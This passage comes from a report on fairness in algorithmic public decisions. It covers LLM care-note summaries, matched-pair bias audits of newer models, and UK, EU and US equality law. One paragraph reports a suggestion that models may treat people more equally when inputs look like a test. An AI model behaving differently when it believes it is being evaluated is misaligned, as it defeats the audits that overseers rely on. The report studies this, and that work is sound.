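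They accept that levelling down may sometimes serve a purpose, for example if developers temporarily weaken a model to stop a company from using it before it works for everyone. Some people also value equality for its own sake. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of participants preferred a more equal division that left both sides worse off. But this preference is hard to defend when it means the system misses cancers it could have found.

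In Johnson County, each place that group A lost went to someone in group B, so the correction was not levelling down. Equalising recall by leaving places empty would have been. In the worked example, cutting group A's recall to 20% would leave about 100 places unused and miss 60 people who would return to jail, with no benefit to group B. An auditor who looked only at the gap in recall could not tell the two policies apart.

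Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum for every group, such as recall of at least 30%, instead of equality. Lowering one group's recall then does not help meet the requirement. On a standard income dataset, they raised the rate of favourable decisions for women to the men's level without changing the men's rate, though overall accuracy fell further than under the usual method. With a fixed number of places, a minimum can be impossible to meet. The county in the example would need at least 130 more places to bring group B up to 30% without taking places from group A.

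## Language models that summarise care records

The four projects in the previous section ranked cases with models trained on records of one outcome, such as a return to jail. English councils have begun to use a different kind of system, the large language model, in social care. It learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next word, and can then write passages of its own. Lepone (2025) reported that more than half of English councils use such models in social work. Some condense long case files. Others, often called digital scribes, record a care assessment, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template. According to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026), dozens of councils are piloting digital scribes.

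A council that buys a language model to summarise care records does not train it, choose labels or set a threshold, and the model may not have learned from the council's past decisions. The model can still pick up bias from the general text it was trained on. It writes a summary one word at a time, and each word depends on everything before it, including whether the notes concern Mr Smith or Mrs Smith. If the books and web pages it learned from describe men's disabilities bluntly and women's indirectly, notes that differ only in the person's gender can produce different summaries. A social worker may read the summary before deciding how much care someone needs and how soon.

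### The study of London care notes

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a study from the London School of Economics, tested four models on real notes from one London council. Social workers wrote these "pen portraits" of older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. From records on 3,046 people, Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would not make sense with the person's sex changed, such as notes that mentioned a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling in each note and wrote a second version with the sex swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith, for example. Rickman kept the 617 pairs in which both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman".

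Four models summarised every version. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma date from 2024, while Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, served as a benchmark. The study ran each model at six maximum lengths, producing 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 matched pairs.

Rickman compared tone using two programs that rate sentences as positive or negative, after rejecting a third because it rated the original notes differently for men and women. Rickman compared content by counting terms for physical health, mental health and appearance, along with subjective words such as "rude". Finally, Rickman tested whether individual words appeared more often for one sex, correcting for the thousands of words tested.

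Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most, although it was five years newer than either.

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

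The last row reflects Gemma's tendency to begin a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. In one pair of summaries, Gemma listed a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, but mentioned only "subsequent health complications" for a woman whose record was otherwise identical. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses, so Gemma was mainly omitting women's illnesses rather than inventing men's.

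Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. Councils give care according to need, so a more negative summary probably helps the person it describes, though an auditor might mistake the tone for bias against men. The average differences were small, with 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. But a social worker reads individual summaries. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times about women and five times about men. That difference could easily be chance, but Rickman points out that a single such remark could affect how a professional treats the woman it describes.

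### From a summary to a care decision

No social worker used these summaries to make a decision, so the study doesn't show that anyone received less care, or even that a reader would have judged the woman's needs to be smaller. Such a judgement is plausible, and researchers could test for it by giving social workers different versions of the same case and comparing the hours of care they recommend.

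The study does not establish which models councils use. It covers short notes from one council and tests only for differences by sex. The versions of Gemma and Llama 3 it tested were small and are now more than two and a half years old. Llama 3 may have had an advantage because it had rewritten the notes it later summarised. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, Rickman says that the research found problems with one model while "more are being deployed all the time".

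A social worker who reviews a summary is less likely to catch omissions than invented facts. If she attended the assessment, she can compare a digital scribe's summary with what she remembers, but a colleague who takes over a twenty-year file and reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that a chest infection is missing.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils about transcription tools. Many were enthusiastic about the time the tools saved, but the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers accept full responsibility for what the tools write but disagree widely about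 how reliable the tools are.

The aggregate utility here is the time saved, which could be large. Rickman cites a forecast in the UK's 2024 budget that language models would bring the health service £500 million to £850 million a year in productivity. A council that chose Llama 3 over Gemma would have avoided the measured bias and might have saved just as much time. Rickman did not compare how accurate or useful the two models' summaries were, so we don't know whether the fairer model's were worse.

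### Matched pairs in place of error rates

Recall and the false positive rate apply only to decisions that are either right or wrong, so they cannot be used to evaluate a summary. There is no single correct summary to compare against and no score to calibrate, and a summary can omit the most important fact even when every sentence in it is true.

The usual fairness measures apply when a language model has to choose a category. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used Llama 3 to predict which of four levels of housing a homeless person would reach, with data on 471 clients of an outreach charity. After further training on these records, the model's recall for one group differed from its overall recall by as much as 20.9 percentage points. Adding summaries of outreach workers' notes reduced the largest gap to 9.7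 points, while accuracy fell from 70.2% to 68.6%. The final test included only about 70 people, so a few cases could account for much of the change.

For prose, Rickman started from counterfactual fairness, which requires the same output whatever a person's group. Two summaries rarely match word for word, even when a model summarises the same note twice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore requires only that the text be similar in the ways that matter for the task. In symbols,

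P(H(Y) = h | x) = P(H(Y) = h | x′), for every h,

where x and x′ are inputs that differ only in a demographic detail, Y is the text that the model writes, and H(Y) is a relevant feature of it, such as whether it mentions the chest infection.

Matched-pair testing estimates the two sides of this equation. Economists developed the method to study employers, sending them equivalent applications under different names. It doesn't require data on later outcomes or base rates. The tester also assigns the trait, so the method works even when data on real applicants are missing, a problem the DWP faced when it tried to test its advances model by sex.

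Language models usually include some randomness, so a difference within one pair of summaries is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a model leaves an infection out of 10% of summaries, regardless of sex. In 1,000 pairs, the infection will be missing from only the woman's summary in about 90 pairs and from only the man's in another 90. If the model instead omits it for 15% of women and 10% of men, those numbers become about 135 and 85. The difference of 50 in 1,000 is the five-point bias. Gemma's totals are therefore much better evidence than the pair about the fall.

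A model can pass this test and still reproduce unfairness in the notes. If social workers wrote less about women's illnesses, a faithful summary would also say less about them. The method also works badly where sex is legitimately relevant, so Rickman excluded such cases.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the 2026 tests have a model give a rating, a ranking or a decision, which is easier to compare than prose. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is the closest to the work of a benefits office. It gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that suggested different races and sexes. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones. When they ranked several together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white ones. Both differences are tiny, and only the second favours white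 claimants.

Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among claimants. When the appeals differed only in the name, nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average gap between races was $36. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap was $121. Lukk concludes that testing with appeals that differ only in the name understates bias, perhaps because models respond differently to something that resembles a test. Chance may explain part of the increase, because the figure counts gaps in either direction and varied appeals can produce larger random gaps. The reason for someone's need mattered far more than race. People who lost income through no fault of their own received $469 more than people who had made a poor choice, a preference that many benefit rules do not allow.

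Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in medical triage, lending and hiring. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, using profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. The models also ranked otherwise identical applicants equally whether they differed in race or in a hobby, so equal treatment in an obvious test need not be a way of hiding racial bias. The lack of significant differences is less reassuring for triage than for hiring, because the triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

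Larger differences appeared when the right answer was unclear. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign emergency calls in English and Mandarin to five levels of urgency. A demographic detail moved the result by an average of 0.015 levels for violence in progress and 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls, such as one about an abandoned bag. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the urgency of the abandoned-bag call but lowered the urgency of a call about a man loitering near a monument. When a caller described the man who had followed them home as Black, the models treated the English call as less urgent, which could leave the caller with less protection.

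Results were similarly uneven in hospital triage. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) took 352 children's emergency cases and added one phrase at a time, such as a statement that the family had no insurance or needed an interpreter. They instructed the models to ignore such facts. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still changed its urgency rating in 16.02% of tests, and in 5.27% after further training on triage cases. Larger models and medical models were not reliably more consistent. But training on nurses' past ratings brings back the problem of biased labels, which a matched-pair test does not detect.

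The dispatch test for race and the hospital test both compared a case with an added detail to one without. Some of the shifts may therefore be a response to any extra detail rather than to its content. In the dispatch test, a version of the call that described a white man would have separated the two explanations.

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 pairs of equally qualified people, in settings that included housing and criminal justice. When the models had to choose one person for a home or a job, all six favoured whoever came first. If an office listed applicants alphabetically, this could disadvantage people whose surnames come late in the alphabet. When the researchers averaged over both orders, the hiring choices tended to favour the candidate from the disadvantaged group. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest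 Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tendency across 18 models, so testers cannot assume that bias will follow the historical pattern.

Evidence on asylum is much weaker. In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed a test similar to Rickman's, using matched pairs for summaries of refugee claims. However, they describe the numbers in their results table as "illustrative placeholders" in its caption, so the numbers cannot count as findings.

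Many of the models in these tests are already old by the standards of the field.

| Test | Decision | Some of the models tested | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickman | Care summaries | Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B; T5, BART | Over 2½ years; about 7 years |
| Guey and colleagues | Police dispatch | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick | Under a year to over 18 months |
| Lukk | Financial aid | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o | Under a year to 2 years |
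| Vohra and Ravikiran | Triage, lending, hiring | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under a year |
| Aljohani and colleagues | Children's triage | Qwen2.5, MedGemma, GPT-OSS | Over a year |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Housing, justice and others | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Qwen3-32B | Under a year to over 18 months |

The most recent group of models, tested by Vohra and Ravikiran, showed the least sign of unequal treatment, but newer models do not always treat people more equally. In the dispatch test, the average shift was 0.033 levels for Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, and 0.221 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026. None of the tests with usable results repeated Rickman's comparison of care summaries, so they cannot show whether newer models still leave out women's illnesses. Rickman has published the code, so a council could run it on the model it plans to buy.

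## What equality law says about accurate averages, unequal effects and corrections

Matched-pair tests can show that a model treats a woman differently from an otherwise identical man. Its designers may answer that the model is right on average, as AMS could have when its score subtracted points for being a woman. Courts rejected that defence in cases about pensions, airport checks and insurance long before anyone made it about AI.

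### True averages about a group

Women live longer than men on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for a woman. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore made its female employees pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund. Marie Manhart and other employees sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled for them in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Nobody disputed the average, but many women do not live as long as the average man. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, protects each employee as an individual.

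An accurate group average can misdescribe many of the group's members. Suppose, for illustration, that retired men live another 15 years on average and women 18, and that lifespans in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight years. About 35% of the women would then die sooner than the average man. Under the department's rule, they would still have paid extra because women live longer on average.

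The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. With a pension of $10,000 a year, the average man in the example would collect $150,000 and the average woman $180,000. The Court replied that insurance always involves such subsidies, as when unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. It added that statistics could also show differences in life expectancy by race, which employers plainly could not use. Chief Justice Burger dissented, arguing that because employers cannot know when any one person will die, it is rational to let them rely on a difference that researchers have confirmed many times.

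In 2001, British immigration officers began questioning passengers at Prague airport before they boarded flights to Britain, to stop those suspected of planning to claim asylum. Most Czech asylum seekers were Roma. Observers from the European Roma Rights Centre recorded that officers refused 68 of 78 Roma passengers and 14 of 6,170 others, so a Roma passenger was almost 400 times as likely to be turned away.

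In the *Roma Rights* case (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the government's explanation that officers questioned Roma more closely because Roma were more likely to claim asylum, not because of their race. The Court of Appeal had accepted that explanation. Baroness Hale reasoned that an officer who suspects someone because of what others in their ethnic group tend to do treats that person worse on racial grounds, even if the suspicion is statistically sound. British law allows no general defence of justification for direct race discrimination, so the accuracy of the officers' suspicions could not justify the treatment.

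A serious practical objection is that questioning everyone closely would have taken far more time, while doing so lightly would have let through many of the people the officers were there to stop. The ruling does not dispute these drawbacks, but it requires the state to bear them instead of Roma travellers.

In the third case, an EU directive required insurers to stop setting prices by sex but let each country exempt insurers that could show an accurate statistical link between sex and risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer group Test-Achats challenged it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court's reasoning was narrower than the case's reputation suggests. It found the exemption inconsistent with the directive's own aim because the directive treated women and men as in comparable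 positions but allowed unequal prices indefinitely. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, had gone further and argued that sex is often a proxy for habits and circumstances that affect life expectancy, and that insurers use it because it is easy to record.

Insurers objected that equal prices ignore real differences and drive away low-risk customers. If it costs €900 a year to insure a young man's car and €600 to insure a young woman's, a single price must be €750 to cover the cost of insuring equal numbers of each. If a third of the women give up driving because of the increase, the average cost rises to €780, and more women may then leave. This danger hardly arises when a public body decides whom to investigate, because nobody can opt out.

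An organisation can break equality law by using a model that accurately copies past human decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications the way its staff had. The program marked down women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the staff had. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had broken the law.

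These rulings apply only when the average concerns a trait that the law protects. A car insurer may still charge by mileage, and a benefits office may still check people with irregular incomes more often. Even for protected traits, the legal claim matters. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin court accepted a risk score that took account of sex, but Loomis had argued that his sentence violated due process, not equal protection.

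### Indirect discrimination, step by step

Most of the models in the earlier cases leave out race and sex, so a claimant has to rely on their effects. Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 sets out the test in a form that breaks down into four steps:

1. The body applies a rule, criterion or practice to everyone.
2. The rule puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage.
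3. The body is pursuing a legitimate aim.
4. The rule is a proportionate way to achieve it. It must serve the aim, no less harmful rule may serve it nearly as well, and the benefit must outweigh the harm.

The claimant has to establish the first two steps and the public body the other two. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*).

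In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a rule puts their group at a disadvantage. Ethnic minority and older civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues, for reasons nobody could identify. The ruling helps people who challenge a complex model, because its disparities may have no simple explanation.

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances is a good example, although no court has ruled on it. The rule is that an official reviews every high-scoring request before payment, whoever made it. To show the disadvantage, the table applies DWP's published ratios to an invented baseline, in which the model flags 2% of requests from the comparison group and a fifth of those flags are correct. The comparison group is UK nationals in the second row and people aged 35 to 44 in the third.

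| Per 10,000 requests | Flags | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Flags needed to find one bad request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 200 | 40 | 160 | 5.0 |
| Non-UK nationals | 454 | 88 | 366 | 5.2 |
| People aged 55 to 65 | 560 | 65 | 495 | 8.6 |

Nationality counts as race under the Act, so a non-UK national could point to 2.3 times as many mistaken reviews. DWP might reply that a delay of about a day is too slight to count as a disadvantage, but that argument would be hard to defend for people who need an advance.

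Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but saving money alone is not. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a pay policy that kept younger probation officers on lower salaries for much longer than before. It held that an employer cannot justify discrimination simply because equal treatment would cost more, though it may rely on a real need to live within its means. DWP could therefore argue that it has a limited number of officials and wants them to stop as many false claims as possible, but not merely that unequal checks are cheaper.

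Most of the dispute would concern proportionality. The model serves its aim, since it finds fraud more often than random checks do. The court would then ask whether a less unequal model would do nearly as well. If a retrained version halved the gap between UK and non-UK nationals and lost 2% of the savings, or £100,000 of the £5 million over three years, DWP would find it hard to defend keeping the old one. If retraining lost 40%, or £2 million, its defence would be much stronger. To make this comparison, a court needs measurements like those from the four public-policy projects.

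Finally, the court would weigh the benefit against the harm. The earlier rough estimates imply a saving of at most £200 for each request wrongly delayed.

A fairness metric therefore provides evidence for the second step and part of the fourth, but it is not enough to complete the test. Tim Peute of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Cursor that assessing bias alone may not be enough for regulators either, and that they should also consider the wider context.

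### Why age is easier to justify than race

DWP's checks on people aged 55 to 65 are harder to defend on the facts than its checks on foreign nationals, because officials need 8.6 checks on the older group to find one bad request. But the Equality Act lets a public body justify even direct age discrimination if it is proportionate, and there is no such general defence for direct race discrimination. With good evidence, DWP could in principle use dates of birth as an input or set a higher threshold for older claimants.

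Lawmakers treat age differently from other protected characteristics partly because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age. A driver who pays more for insurance at 20 will usually pay less at 50, so unequal treatment can even out over a lifetime. This argument fails when a decision can lead to a person's death, as it can for a 28-year-old waiting for a liver. Another reason is that age has more bearing on what people need and can do.

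Courts elsewhere draw similar distinctions. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights said that no democratic society could justify a difference in treatment based decisively on ethnic origin. Under the US Constitution, courts apply strict scrutiny when a government distinguishes by race and a less strict test when it distinguishes by sex, but they require only a rational reason when it distinguishes by age.

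*Craig v. Boren* (1976) shows how demanding the middle standard can be. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women that age. Although the men were 11 times as likely to be arrested, the Supreme Court struck down the law because a 2% arrest rate linked being male to drunk driving too weakly to justify restricting all young men.

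### Proof and remedies

A claimant has to discover a disparity before challenging it. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, a bank's website refuses someone a loan. The applicant sees only that refusal, not the bank's refusal rates for women and men. Similarly, a person flagged by a fraud model does not see how often the model flags people in different groups.

Proving discrimination may not cancel the debt either. In a 2026 issue of the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, lawyers from several countries considered an invented case in which a government's fraud model was biased against foreigners. The model flagged a Mr Capone, who could not prove that he had been unemployed when he received unemployment benefit. In *Case 6*, however, Zußner (2026) argues that an Austrian court could set aside both the repayment order and the penalty if the outcome was discriminatory. A campaign group could also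 ask the Austrian authorities how many citizens and non-citizens the model had flagged.

In the German contribution to *Case 6*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think a German court would uphold the repayment order. Capone has to prove that he was entitled to the money, and officials may use what an unlawful screening method turns up. He also cannot avoid repayment by arguing that citizens who cheated were never checked. On this view, many parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could have proved that the selection was discriminatory and still owed the money. They would have had to argue separately that the bills were disproportionate.

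Equality law also offers little to people whom a model singles out for a trait that no statute protects. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that AI systems can create new categories of people that do not correlate with any protected characteristic. For example, a model might wrongly flag everyone who moved home twice in a year as suspicious. If those people are of all ages, sexes and ethnic origins, they have no discrimination claim, even if the model treats them unfairly.

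### Whether a correction is itself discrimination

A public body that finds a disparity may want to use a trait such as race or sex to correct it. It can use the trait to test the model, to train it (as Amsterdam did when it reweighted past cases by nationality), or to make each decision, by giving groups separate thresholds. Testing alone carries the least legal risk, because it changes nobody's treatment, and separate thresholds carry the most.

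EU law allows some "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, and the main cases on it concern jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from another German state that still let the employer choose a man for reasons specific to him. Separate thresholds are automatic, as Bremen's rule was, so they would be hard to defend without some individual review. Reweighting is probably safer because the finished model applies one rule to everyone, though neither case dealt with anything like it.

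British law gives public bodies more freedom to correct for disadvantage. Section 158 of the Equality Act permits proportionate measures to reduce a disadvantage that a body reasonably thinks is connected with a protected characteristic. In *R (Z) v Hackney* (2020), the UK Supreme Court upheld a housing association's policy of letting its homes only to Orthodox Jews, which in practice excluded a mother whose children urgently needed a suitable home. The judges accepted evidence that the community had particular difficulty finding housing, and the association controlled only about 1% of the area's social homes. By the same reasoning, a council could perhaps reserve places in a support programme for a group that its model tended to miss, if it had measured the problem and kept the number of reserved places small.

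Recruitment has a stricter rule, which allows an employer to prefer someone from a disadvantaged group only when the candidates are equally qualified. Cheshire Police tried to satisfy it by treating all 127 applicants who passed an interview as equally qualified, but their scores ranged too widely for that to be true. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had done well but was rejected.

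American law restricts corrections by race the most. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. This rules out separate thresholds in hiring, even when they would equalise recall between groups. Outside employment, separate racial thresholds would usually face strict scrutiny, as they would in bail decisions.

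The law is less clear about what a developer may do before using a model. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a lawsuit over disparate impact. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was race discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. By analogy, a city could compare several models for bias during development and choose a fairer one, but it would have a weak legal case if it changed the results after seeing who had done well.

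The US government now takes a stricter view. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who chose the less biased of two equally accurate models to help Black applicants could be breaking the law. The opinion relies partly on a concurrence and a dissent, neither of which is binding. The hospital vendor's correction would be easier to defend than most, because predicting illness instead of cost served the care programme's own purpose, whatever its effect on racial balance.

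### The AI Act's rules on bias

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent discrimination before a system affects anyone. For systems it classifies as high-risk, Article 10 requires developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Developers must look for and take steps against biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also state what their data are supposed to measure, which might have exposed the American hospital score's use of cost as a proxy for illness. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess, before they first use a high-risk system, which groups it will affect and how it might harm them. Neither article specifies a fairness measure or a maximum permissible gap between groups.

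These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) cites delays in writing the technical standards as one reason. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as policing, welfare and education. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their designs change significantly. A benefits office that introduces a model in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply, while one that introduces it in January 2028 would have to comply immediately.

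Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers welfare-fraud models. Leonardo Parona, who wrote the EU answer in *Case 6*, argues that the invented model is not high-risk because it only prepares a human assessment and because the Act excludes fraud detection. Both arguments look weak. The exclusion for financial fraud is part of the entry on credit scoring, and a separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. The exception for preparatory work does not apply to systems that profile individuals, as a personal fraud score does. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027.

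The 2026 amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data. EU data protection law restricts the use of facts such as ethnic origin, religion and health, although its list of sensitive data does not include sex, age or nationality. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The European Union cites risk scores for public permits and licences as an example of where testing for bias is needed.

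An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions suit a single round of testing and reweighting, but they are poorly suited to separate thresholds, which require everyone's ethnic origin for as long as the system runs. Because the data cannot be shared, an outside auditor may also have to send tests to the agency and receive only totals, as journalists did in Amsterdam.

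In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep this use strictly necessary and narrowly defined, according to the National Law Review. The final text mostly does so. But it also states that the extended permission creates no duty to test, so an agency whose system is not high-risk need not test for bias, though equality law may still give it reason to. The Act does not apply in Britain. Data protection law there already permits the use of ethnic data for equality monitoring, and after *Bridges*, a public body that never checks for bias risks breaching the equality duty.

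### The American retreat from disparate impact

American law on unequal effects began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at higher rates and had little to do with how well people did the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII banned them even without intent to discriminate, and Congress wrote the principle into the statute in 1991.

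A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The Constitution offers less protection, since the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another.

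Title VII covers public bodies only as employers. For their dealings with residents, the main federal protection was Title VI. Its ban on unintended discriminatory effects came from agencies' regulations, not the statute, so the government could remove it without an act of Congress. An executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*. The order also directed agencies to give such cases low priority and called for the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state bans on disparate impact, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

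The Department of Justice (2025) removed the ban from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, deleting a provision against "criteria or methods of administration" that had discriminatory effects, as Dorsey & Whitney (2025) reports. The Department of Commerce (2026) followed in April 2026, the Department of Transportation (2026) in June, and the Department of Education (2026) in July, the same month as the health department. The Department of Labor's change took effect on 2 July, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026).

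The repeal matters more than its technical form suggests, because people could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI themselves, as McGuireWoods (2025) points out. They depended on federal agencies to investigate. A resident of a neighbourhood that police software targeted could once complain to the Department of Justice about the effect alone. Now the resident has to show that the police meant to discriminate. Statistics can still serve as evidence of that, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?*

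Employment law has changed less, because Congress would have to amend Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, told its staff in September 2025 to close all pending disparate-impact charges. The Office of Legal Counsel then concluded in its June 2026 opinion that the commission's guidelines on such cases are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. The opinion would let an employer defend any practice that is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

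The opinion would also require claimants to produce evidence of an "equally effective" alternative. Read literally, this requirement would defeat a claimant whose fairer model was 1% less precise than the employer's. Under the European proportionality test, a court could require the fairer model because the loss of precision is so small. Claimants would still have a case under either test if they could show that the employer's model was well short of the fairness-accuracy frontier.

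The opinion binds only the commission and is not a court ruling, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes. Employees can still bring their own claims. Former leaders of the commission have warned that the opinion puts employers at risk, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), presumably because a company that relied on it could still lose in court. On 30 June the commission went on to withdraw its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, and in October a proposal to withdraw the disparate-impact guidelines went to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

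The federal changes also leave state laws in force, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which offers some of the strongest protection against public bodies, forbids state and local government to use methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender. Its wording is close to that of the deleted federal rule, and it lets the people affected sue. A Chicago resident could therefore challenge a city risk score for its effects alone, while someone in a state without such a law would usually have to prove intent.
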